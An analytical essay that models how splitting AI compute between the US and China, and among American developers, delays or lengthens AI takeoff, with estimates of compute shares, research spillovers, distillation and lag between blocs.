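About 18% of the world's compute is outside both the United States and China, and its effect on the frontier can be estimated with the same formula. If American developers could use all of it, the leading bloc's share would rise from 0.72 to 0.90, a factor of 1.25. At the latest growth rates, every threshold would be reached 1.6 months earlier. This gain would happen once, and the frontier would then advance at the same rate as before. Adding countries to a bloc raises the growth rate permanently only if their compute grows faster than the bloc's own.

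### Why takeoff lasts about as long

At a constant growth rate g, the split delays both the start and the end of takeoff by ln(1/s) / g, so takeoff lasts just as long.

By default, GATE requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP for full automation. The largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25, so 10.8 OOMs remain. The default FLOP gap is 55% of this distance, or 5.9 OOMs, so automation begins to spread once the largest run reaches about 10^30.6. If compute grows 3.3-fold and software 2-fold every year, the largest run grows by 0.82 OOMs per year, ignoring the training fraction and the boost that GATE allows for extra inference. The table gives the number of years after the start of 2025.

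| | One world | s = 0.90 | s = 0.72 | s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Takeoff ends | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Duration | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These dates show how small the delay is compared with the other quantities. They are not a forecast, because GATE's planner would change investment along the way. *GATE* allows the requirement for full automation to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a range of 8 OOMs, whereas halving the largest training run is a change of 0.3 OOMs.

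The duration changes slightly when growth speeds up or slows down, because the delay at any threshold depends on how fast the largest run is growing when it gets there. Davidson expected the largest run to grow by about 0.7 OOMs per year at first and 0.4 once the training fraction stops rising. If takeoff begins in the fast period and ends in the slow one, a share of 0.72 delays the start by 2.4 months and the end by 4.3. Takeoff then lasts about two months longer, out of a calculated total of eight years. AI systems that help with research complicate this further, since how much they can do depends on the level of compute as well as its growth.

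### When one bloc grows faster

So far the shares have been constant. Now let the larger bloc start with 90% of the world's compute and grow 3.5-fold per year, while the smaller one grows 2-fold. The weighted average of the continuous rates is

0.90 × 1.253 + 0.10 × 0.693 = 1.197

which is a world growth rate of about 3.3-fold. Frontier compute grows 3.5-fold. (Adding up the stocks after a full year gives 3.35-fold for the world, because the faster bloc's share rises during the year.)

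World compute soon grows almost as fast as the leading bloc's compute, because the leading bloc has 94% of the total after one year and 98% after three. In the third year, world compute already grows 3.45-fold. A one-world model that tracks the actual total is therefore only slightly wrong. With constant software, the leading bloc takes 7.35 years to grow by 4 OOMs, and the world total takes about a month longer.

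Extrapolating today's world growth rate is a bigger mistake. At a constant 3.31-fold growth per year, growing by 4 OOMs takes 7.7 years, about four months more than the leading bloc needs. A modeller who has only world data should still expect the world growth rate to drift towards that of the faster bloc.

It matters more if the smaller bloc is the faster one. Suppose that it starts with 10% of the world's compute and grows 5-fold per year, against 3.3-fold for the larger bloc. It has to make up a factor of 9, and it gains on the leader by a factor of 5/3.3, or 1.52, every year. The two stocks are equal after

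ln 9 / ln 1.52 = 5.3 years

Until the smaller bloc's compute stock overtakes the larger bloc's, frontier compute grows 3.3-fold per year and the smaller bloc's rapid growth does not affect it, provided that the blocs' software remains equal. Frontier compute then grows 5-fold per year. World compute growth rises gradually, from 3.4-fold per year at the start to 4.1-fold when the stocks are equal, and continues towards 5-fold. World growth therefore overstates frontier growth before the overtaking date and understates it afterwards.

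If the follower overtook the leader during takeoff, it would shorten takeoff. If takeoff begins at the start of this example and spans a gap of 4 OOMs, with software constant, the original leader would need 7.7 years to cross the gap alone. The follower reaches the end of the gap first, after 7.1 years, even though it was far behind when takeoff began.

Under GATE's accumulation rule, the smaller bloc's largest training run overtakes the larger bloc's later than its compute stock does. When the two blocs have the same yearly training compute, the faster-growing one has accumulated less because it did less training in earlier years. In this example, the delay is about nine months if software is constant, or six months if software doubles every year.

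A Chinese growth rate of 5-fold is well above the 2025 estimates, in which even Huawei chips and smuggled chips grew only about 4-fold. If China's entire stock grew at Huawei's 3.9-fold rate and everyone else's kept growing 3-fold, China would need more than eight years to catch up. At the high end of the smuggling estimates, where China's stock grew slightly faster than the rest of the world's, catching up would take roughly half a century.

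The smaller bloc can also reach the frontier by putting more of its compute into one run. The largest run in a list of findings from Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI trained on about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in July 2025. Newer models have probably used more, but developers rarely disclose the amount. The world's stock in mid-2025 was around 12 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year at the speed that *GATE* gives for an H100. Training Grok 4 therefore used about 0.14% of a year's world compute.

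China had roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the time. It could have matched that run with about 1.6% of its yearly compute, a high fraction by current standards but far below the 10% that Davidson considered a realistic maximum. No chip reaches its rated speed in training, so the real fractions of chip time are higher for both blocs. The bloc with the larger stock is certain to have the larger run only if both train at similar fractions, or if the leader trains at its maximum fraction and the follower cannot exceed that fraction.

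This calculation assumes that one developer could use all of China's chips together, but they are too scattered for that. If the largest sites are a better guide to the largest runs than national stocks are, China has to close the 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 instead of a 9-fold gap. Overtaking would then take 6.4 years in the example with 5-fold growth.

### The starting run comes from a divided world

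The delay formula compares a divided world with a hypothetical one in which a single developer can use all the chips. The models, however, start from real training runs. *GATE* starts from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of Google's run for Gemini Ultra, and Davidson also started from the largest run that a developer had carried out. Those developers could not use China's chips or each other's, so their runs already reflect the division, and multiplying them by s would count it twice.

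In Davidson's model the correction cancels out. Let v be the largest observed run as a fraction of the whole world's compute. The same run is a larger fraction of its own bloc's compute, v/s. Putting this into the two-bloc rule gives

frontier = (v/s) × S × (s × Q) = v × S × Q

The share s no longer appears in the formula, so dividing world compute changes neither the level of the frontier nor any date, as long as v follows its observed path. If the modeller takes v from 2025 data and s changes later, the frontier then depends on the leading bloc's growth, as in the examples above.

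The protection is weaker in GATE, because its planner can draw on the whole world's stock. By default, GATE starts with 10^28 effective FLOP per year for running AI systems. If the planner used a tenth as much for training, it would add 10^27 FLOP in the first year and match Google's run in 18 days. After a few months the observed starting value would hardly matter, and the largest run would pool the world's compute. A two-bloc version of GATE therefore has to limit each bloc's planner to that bloc's chips, even if it starts from a realistic run.

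GATE's estimate of usable compute is much less certain than the American share of world compute. Epoch AI started with estimates of about 10^29 FLOP per year or more for the world's hardware and reduced them to 10^28 because it thought developers were unlikely to be able to use all of it for AI training. It considers the result uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, whereas counting only the American share would reduce it by a factor of 1.4.

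### The limit on the training fraction

Dividing the world's chips starts to affect the size of the largest training run when the leading developers can no longer increase the fraction of chips they use. Davidson caps this fraction at 10% of world compute. If no developer can use the other bloc's chips, the natural equivalent is 10% of its own bloc's stock. That is 7.2% of world compute for the United States alone, 9% for everyone outside China, and 1% for China.

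Until the leading bloc reaches its limit, the frontier can grow as it does in a one-world model. After that, the bloc's largest run can grow only as fast as its chip stock and software, while the one-world run can still take a larger fraction of the world's chips. Once the one-world run also reaches its limit, the frontier in the divided world is s times the one-world frontier, and the delay reaches its full value of ln(1/s) / g.

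This can lengthen takeoff as well as postpone it. Davidson's simple calculation, in which the rising fraction covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, gives 7.5 years before rounding. Suppose that takeoff starts on the same date in a divided world and the limit is proportionally lower. The fraction then covers less of the gap, which leaves more to cross at 0.4 OOMs per year:

| Leading bloc's share | Covered by the rising fraction | Length of takeoff |
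|---|---|---|
| One world | 1.00 OOM | 7.5 years |
| s = 0.90 | 0.95 OOM | 7.6 years |
| s = 0.72 | 0.86 OOM | 7.9 years |
| s = 0.50 | 0.70 OOM | 8.3 years |

Here the split lengthens takeoff by the full delay because the bloc reaches its limit during takeoff. If the bloc reached its limit before takeoff began, the split would delay the start and end of takeoff equally, as before, without changing its duration.

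The case for lowering the limit is not conclusive. Davidson's figure was a guess, and it already left 90% of the world's compute for other uses and other developers. A US laboratory could still use 10% of world compute if it had access to 14% of the American stock, and Davidson's argument does not rule that out. The lower limit is the consistent choice for a modeller who thinks competing demand for chips inside each bloc keeps the fraction down.

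How soon the limit matters depends on how fast the training fraction rises. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold per year since 2020. The world's compute stock has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, so the fraction has been rising roughly 1.5-fold per year, if the different periods are comparable. At that pace, a training fraction of 0.14% of world compute in mid-2025 would reach 10% after about ten years. It would reach the American limit of 7.2% some nine months earlier. If the fraction tripled every year, as Davidson thought it might after investors "wake up", it would reach the one-world limit in about four years and the American limit less than four months before that.

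Compute for the largest training run grows faster than any bloc's chip stock until the stock limits it. With constant software, growth would then slow from 5-fold to about 3.3-fold. This slowdown is much larger than any change from using the leading bloc's growth rate instead of the world's.

A training run would meet practical obstacles well before it used 10% of a year's world compute. Davidson's example of a 10% run used 30% of the world's chips for four months. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records for June 2025, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5% of the world's stock. Four months on that site would provide less than 1% of a year's world compute. The size of the largest site has since grown about as fast as the world's stock, so its share has changed little. Most sites are much smaller. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data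 centers* hold 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about 0.5% each.

A developer could link several sites for one training run, but it would first need the right to use enough chips. At the end of 2025, 30% of the world's stock was about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, and 30% of the American stock was about 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about electric power that the company had about 1.7 million in total. For now, a single developer's chip holdings limit the largest run more than its bloc's total stock does.

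## How compute is spread among developers inside a bloc

American developers do not train together any more than the two blocs do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own models, so the frontier may follow the compute of the largest single developer, not that of its bloc or the world. To allow for this, the training fraction u can be split into two factors:

largest run = Q × m × k × S

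Here m is the developer's share of the bloc's compute stock, Q, and k is the fraction of the developer's compute that goes into its largest run. The growth rates add as before:

frontier speed = growth of Q + growth of m + growth of k + growth of S

The developer's compute grows with both its bloc's stock, Q, and its share of that stock, m. A developer that is gaining share can therefore move the frontier faster than its bloc's stock grows, until it has no more share to gain.

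### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. The last column gives each median as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's main estimate of the compute then in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of operating world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
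| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares depend on how long buyers take to install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which means 16 million of the roughly 20 million chips sold are in operation. A two-quarter delay would reduce that to 12 million. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% and the five developers' combined share at probably under half. OpenAI's share of all chips sold, including those not yet installed, is 8.5% worldwide, or 12% of the American stock if all its chips are in the United States.

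Chip ownership is a poor guide to these shares. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but much of it served cloud customers and recommendation systems. DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI, which rents its chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, but Epoch AI believes these five had the most compute in the world.

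OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres' electric power rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, while the world's stock grew threefold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives an estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending, which implies that its compute grew 3.2-fold, only slightly more than the world's stock. Anthropic's compute grew about 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million.

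Anthropic has continued to gain on OpenAI. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. If each company's compute grew in line with its spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in spring 2027. The largest developer's compute would then grow fourfold per year instead of threefold, even if the American stock kept growing at the same rate.

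### How much of its compute a developer puts into one run

Developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares spent on final training runs were 22.6% and 12.3%.

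A follower may need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for the leader, which would let it put more of its compute into training. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the other half to serving users. If a tenth of that first half went to final training runs, k was at most about 5%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for training runs in 2025, falling to 20% by late 2027. The forecast appears to count more than final training runs, but the gap is still large.

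With OpenAI's numbers for the end of 2025, the formula gives

14.8 million × 0.118 × 0.05 = 87,000 H100-equivalents running for a year

At rated speed, that is 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15–35% of their rated speed in most training, which would give 4 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is in that range.

The run uses 0.6% of the American stock's yearly compute, so it could grow about 17-fold before reaching Davidson's limit of 10%. A developer would reach that limit if it had half of its bloc's compute and put a fifth of that share into one run.

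### The ceiling on a developer's share

Epoch AI argues that the leading laboratories can expand their compute faster than the world's stock grows for only a few more years. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold per year while the world's stock grows threefold, so they reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

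The time until a developer reaches its ceiling follows from the growth rates:

time to ceiling = ln(c/m) / (g_D − g_Q)

Here c is the largest share that the developer can obtain, g_D is the continuous growth rate of its compute and g_Q is that of the stock. If the developer can use only its own bloc's chips, and the bloc's stock grows as fast as the world's, it reaches the ceiling sooner by

ln(1/s) / (g_D − g_Q)

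The denominator is the difference between two growth rates, so a modest change in available chips can change the date substantially. The table gives the number of years after the end of 2025, starting from the shares of operating compute above. The 50% ceiling for OpenAI is arbitrary. The ceiling for all five developers combined is 100% because they cannot use more than the total, but those rows assume that all five grow fourfold per year.

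| | World's chips | Chips outside China (s = 0.90) | US chips (s = 0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reaches 50%, stock grows 3× | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI reaches 50%, stock grows 2.6× | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| All five reach 100%, stock grows 3× | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| All five reach 100%, stock grows 2.6× | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Restricting developers to American chips makes them reach the ceiling 14 months earlier if the stock grows threefold a year, and 9 months earlier if it grows 2.6-fold. The effect on the frontier is smaller because a developer's compute keeps growing after it reaches the ceiling, at threefold a year instead of fourfold. By the time the developer would also have reached the ceiling in a one-world model, it has 28% less compute than in that model, which puts it 3.6 months behind if software is held constant.

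The dates depend heavily on the developer's growth rate. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold per year, as the spending-based estimate implies for 2025, and the world's stock grew threefold per year, OpenAI would take about 20 years to reach half of the world's compute.

Some of the companies' plans also suggest that their growth will slow before they reach a ceiling. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and plans to have 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 a year later and more than 15 in 2028, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026). If each gigawatt provides a third more compute every year, as OpenAI's recently did, Anthropic's compute would grow 4.8-fold in 2026 but only about 2.5-fold in 2027. The 2027 rate is roughly the current growth rate of the world's stock, so Anthropic's share would level off at around 13%.

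However, such plans tend to grow. Long Yue (2026) notes in *Pre-IPO Arms Race*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic told investors in December 2025 it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. The deals it has announced since October 2025 could cost $517 billion over about ten years. Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

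In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026) expects the two companies to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. That would put the ceiling earlier than most of the dates in the table.

After reaching the ceiling, the leading developers could keep growing their compute fourfold per year only if the whole industry grew faster. Epoch AI calculates that investment would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. But the compute stock would keep growing for years even if investment stayed flat.

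### The AI Futures Project's accounting

A country with less compute can still have the largest project if it concentrates its chips more. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated how large a project China could build this way. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027.

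No company in either country had a large share of the world's compute. Google had about 15%, not all of it used for AI, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had barely 1%. In the AI 2027 scenario, China begins in 2026 to combine two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, in a single national project. American companies remain separate, but the leader's share of world compute rises to 15–20%.

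The American leader then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. If both grow 3.4-fold per year, the rate that *Compute Forecast* projects for the leading company, this is a lag of

ln(1.5) / ln(3.4) = 0.33 years to ln(2) / ln(3.4) = 0.57 years

or 4 to 7 months. In the scenario, China is 3 to 6 months behind.

The AI Futures Project considered these assumptions favourable to China. They require China to pool almost all its compute within about a year, while the United States enforces its export controls poorly and US companies barely pool theirs.

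The American half of the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would have 9% of world compute around the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 8.5% of all chips sold. The forecast projected a 14% share for the year from April 2026. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in 2026, the company will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the world's stock.

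The estimate of China's stock now looks too high. China had about 1.73 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or 8.5% of the world total. A project with two-thirds of that compute would have had 1.15 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic, and one with all of it would only have matched OpenAI.

Counting chips that Chinese developers rent abroad makes the comparison closer. ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by adding up Chinese companies' workloads. Two-thirds of the lower figure is 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. But Beijing would find it hard to requisition chips in foreign data centres for a national project.

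### Pooling since 2025

China has started to pool compute for many users at once. Its Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 calls for a National Unified Computing Power Network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the network is meant to pool computing resources nationally and route work between them. She sees it as part of an effort to get more out of the chips China already has, in response to US export controls.

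China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long project that, once complete, would let users draw on AI computing as easily as they switch on a light. According to *China plans $295 billion AI investment focused on interconnected network*, most of the $295 billion for the related investment plan will come from state-backed sources, and China's economic planning agency is coordinating the work. The network will run mostly on Chinese chips, according to Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (2026).

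China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the network already has more than 70 data links between computing hubs and major regions. It puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 2.8 times the level a year earlier. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so this equals about 2.2 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

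In the formula, a shared network mainly helps China get more work from its compute stock, Q, and does little to raise m, the share that one developer can use. A government that can route work across the country could later give one project priority, but China's published plans describe a service for many customers.

Chinese developers also remain separate companies with modest budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over roughly a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so none of them can easily buy up the country's compute.

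In the United States, the rental market has concentrated compute more than the government has. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX's AI division had used for its own models. The site has 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Long Yue reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract to May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Compute can therefore move between competing American developers within months.

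### When the bloc boundary binds

OpenAI's 8.5% of the world's chips is the product of the American share of the world's stock and OpenAI's share of the American stock:

0.085 = 0.72 × 0.118

With compute growing 2.6-fold and software 2-fold per year, the division between blocs (a factor of 0.72) currently sets the frontier back by 2.4 months, and the division among firms (a factor of 0.118) sets it back by about 16 months. These delays are relative to a single project that uses every AI chip in the world, which nobody expects, but a less extreme comparison gives a similar result. A project with two-thirds of the American stock would have 5.7 times as much compute as OpenAI, a lead of about 13 months.

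The bloc boundary starts to limit the leading American developers once they use most of the compute their bloc can spare. If all five keep quadrupling their compute each year and can use only chips in the United States, they will reach that point between mid-2027 and early 2028. One developer can then increase its share only if another's shrinks, and the five together can grow only as fast as the American stock. A government project that pooled American chips would reach the same limit sooner. If the developers' growth slows to the stock's rate before then, as Anthropic's capacity plan implies, the division of compute among firms will continue to limit each developer more than the bloc boundary does.

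China's whole stock of chips is about the size of one American developer's, so pooling all of it would only bring a Chinese project roughly level with that developer. The comparison is also getting worse for China. If its stock grows 2.8-fold in 2026, the rate that China Daily reports for the year to June, it will reach about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of what OpenAI will have if its compute grows fourfold. A Chinese project could still do a larger training run than OpenAI by using a bigger fraction of its compute. It would need to use about 1.4 times OpenAI's fraction if it had all of China's chips, and about 2.2 times if it had two-thirds of them.

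## Software progress when research is partly shared between blocs

The size of a bloc's largest training run also depends on its software efficiency, S. The calculations so far gave both blocs the same S, as the one-world models do. This is accurate only if good ideas reach both blocs at the same time.

### The spillover rate

In *GATE*, software efficiency grows at the rate θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ. To divide the world, replace the world's research investment, I, with each bloc's own effort plus a part of the other's:

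research input in A = I_A + σ × I_B

research input in B = I_B + σ × I_A

These equations extend the published GATE model. The spillover rate, σ, is the fraction of one bloc's research that also advances the other's software. If σ = 1, both blocs' research inputs equal the world total, I_A + I_B, and the equations reduce to the one-world model. If σ = 0, each bloc's input is only its own research.

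Let a be A's share of the world's research. As a fraction of the world total, the two inputs are then

e_A = a + σ × (1 − a)

e_B = (1 − a) + σ × a

If bloc A does 90% of the world's research (a = 0.9) and half of each bloc's research reaches the other (σ = 0.5), A can use 95% of the world's research to improve its software and B can use 55%. The same spillover rate adds 5 percentage points to A's research input and 45 to B's.

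The value of *a* depends on what counts as research. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1, though the Chinese figure probably misses much state money. But Chinese researchers write 23.2% of the world's AI publications, well above the American share. The compute ratio falls between these two. Compute is also a sensible proxy because experiments use so much of it. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. The examples below therefore use compute shares.

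### Lost speed and lost level

Suppose the blocs share all research until some date and only a fraction σ of it afterwards. Their software is equally good on that date because both keep the earlier research. Only their research input changes, so each bloc's software growth falls to e^λ times its former rate, where e is the research input still available to that bloc as a fraction of the combined total. With GATE's λ of 0.14 and no spillovers (σ = 0), a bloc that does 90% of the research keeps 98.5% of its former growth rate, and a bloc that does 10% keeps 72%.

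Growth later recovers, because a bloc whose software has fallen behind has more easy ideas left to find. Eventually software again grows r times as fast as research input, where r = λ/φ. Setting the growth rate in GATE's equation to that constant and solving for S shows that the level of software is proportional to research input raised to the power r. The lasting loss is therefore a lower level:

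software in a bloc / software in one world = e^r

Davidson's 2023 value is r = 1.25, and GATE's newer defaults give r = 0.44. The table shows each bloc's long-run software as a percentage of the one-world level when the leading bloc has 90% of the research.

| Spillover rate (σ) | Leader, r = 1.25 | Leader, r = 0.44 | Follower, r = 1.25 | Follower, r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
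| 0.5 | 94% | 98% | 47% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 97% | 25% | 61% |
| 0 | 88% | 95% | 6% | 36% |

Research spillovers matter far more to the lagging bloc than to the leading one. If compute grows 2.6-fold and software 2-fold per year, ending all sharing delays the leading bloc by about a month at r = 1.25 and by ten days at r = 0.44. If the leading bloc were the United States alone, with 72% of the research and no outside help, the delay would be up to three months, in addition to the 2.4 months from its smaller compute stock.

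The loss also takes years to arrive. If one-world software grows at a steady rate g_S, integrating GATE's equation gives the ratio t years after the split:

[e^λ + (1 − e^λ) × exp(−φ × g_S × t)]^(1/φ)

The exponential term represents knowledge from before the split. Both blocs keep that knowledge, but it counts for less as new discoveries accumulate. With φ at about 0.32 and software doubling every year, the weight of the old knowledge halves roughly every three years. A follower with 10% of the research and no spillovers would still have 53% of one-world software after five years, and that share would continue to fall toward 36%.

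The initial slowdown is larger in Davidson's version. He ties software to cumulative research spending, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Without spillovers, the leader's software growth therefore immediately falls to 90% of its former rate and the follower's to 10%.

In the long run, the leader's software grows r times as fast as I_A + σ × I_B. Frontier software progress therefore depends on a research input between the larger bloc's and the world total, but much closer to the larger bloc's. With σ = 0.5, only about 5% of the leader's research input comes from the follower.

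Adding the two efforts together assumes that the blocs work on different problems. If American and Chinese researchers would have found the same trick in the same month, sharing it helps very little, and the one-world model overstates how much a split would slow software progress.

### Papers and open weights

Published research flows both ways, but Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that private American firms have pulled back from sharing their best findings. Many Chinese laboratories still publish detailed technical reports. A model might therefore use two spillover rates for published work, with the higher rate from China to the United States.

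The most valuable ideas have mostly travelled from the US to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek has also contributed methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, which does reinforcement learning with less compute.

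Copying can be quick even when the inventor reveals little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible helps followers decide where to put their effort.

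Some developers also release a model's weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces how such models spread through software repositories, scientific papers and patents. American and Chinese developers use each other's models. In papers with company authors, firms from each country refer to models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. American patents almost never mention Chinese models, though this may reflect legal caution more than actual use.

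Export controls may even have increased this kind of sharing. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied language-model repositories for development much more often around major US policy announcements, while American developers barely changed their behaviour. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. The timing does not prove that the controls caused either change, but it is a reason not to assume that σ falls whenever governments divide the chip supply.

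Open weights are an unreliable way to share research between blocs, since a company can stop releasing them at any time. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases, and Meta has backed away from its earlier commitment to openness. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter export controls, claims that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models proprietary. By contrast, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time.

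### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation also works between rivals, since a follower can query the leader's model and train its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which spread their queries over many accounts to hide their source.

Distillation does not take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part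 of its training method.

Much of the gain from distillation also disappears in very small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored only 28.9%. Distillation does not replace the trial-and-error training that gives models broad reasoning skills, so a follower still has to build the infrastructure for that training itself.

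A published algorithm improves the follower's software, but the follower must still supply the training compute. Training on a rival model's outputs also gives the follower some of the benefit of the rival's training compute. The spillover rate does not capture this well, so a two-bloc model needs a separate multiplier, d, on the follower's largest run. This multiplier can bring the follower closer to the leader but not past it, because a follower that has caught up has no better model to copy.

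Leading developers can limit distillation by restricting access to their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, though its staff had been using a version since February. Developers also share information about suspicious accounts. In a late November analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

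### Hiring and theft

Researchers take what they know to their next employer. The AI Futures Project describes companies hiring away competitors' staff and questioning them about technical secrets. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

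That flow may be shrinking. The Next Web, citing Stanford's index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with most of the decline in the last year. This weakens a channel from China to the United States, but the figure does not measure how many researchers take American methods back to China.

Theft is harder to observe. The AI Futures Project believes that laboratories in both countries constantly obtain each other's algorithmic secrets, often by legal means such as reading papers or talking to a rival's model. Governments could tighten security, but researchers isolated on a military base without phones may quit, so a policy that lowers σ can also lower the leader's research effort, I_A.

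Stealing a finished model's weights, unlike stealing an algorithm, gives the thief the benefit of the leader's training run as well as its software. The thief's lag behind the leader then falls almost to zero until the leader trains a better model.

### The lag that compute predicts

Nobody appears to have measured σ directly. The gap between American and Chinese models offers an indirect test. If both blocs have the same software and train with the same fraction of their compute, the follower's largest run is smaller by the ratio of the compute stocks. To catch up with the leader's present run, it needs

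lag = ln(Q_A / Q_B) / g

where g is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest run. The United States has about 7.2 times as much compute as China.

| Yearly growth | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| Compute 3.3×, software constant | 20 months |
| Compute 2.6×, software 2× | 14 months |
| Compute 3.3×, software 3× | 10 months |
| Largest run 5×, software 2× | 10 months |
| Largest run 5×, software 3× | 9 months |

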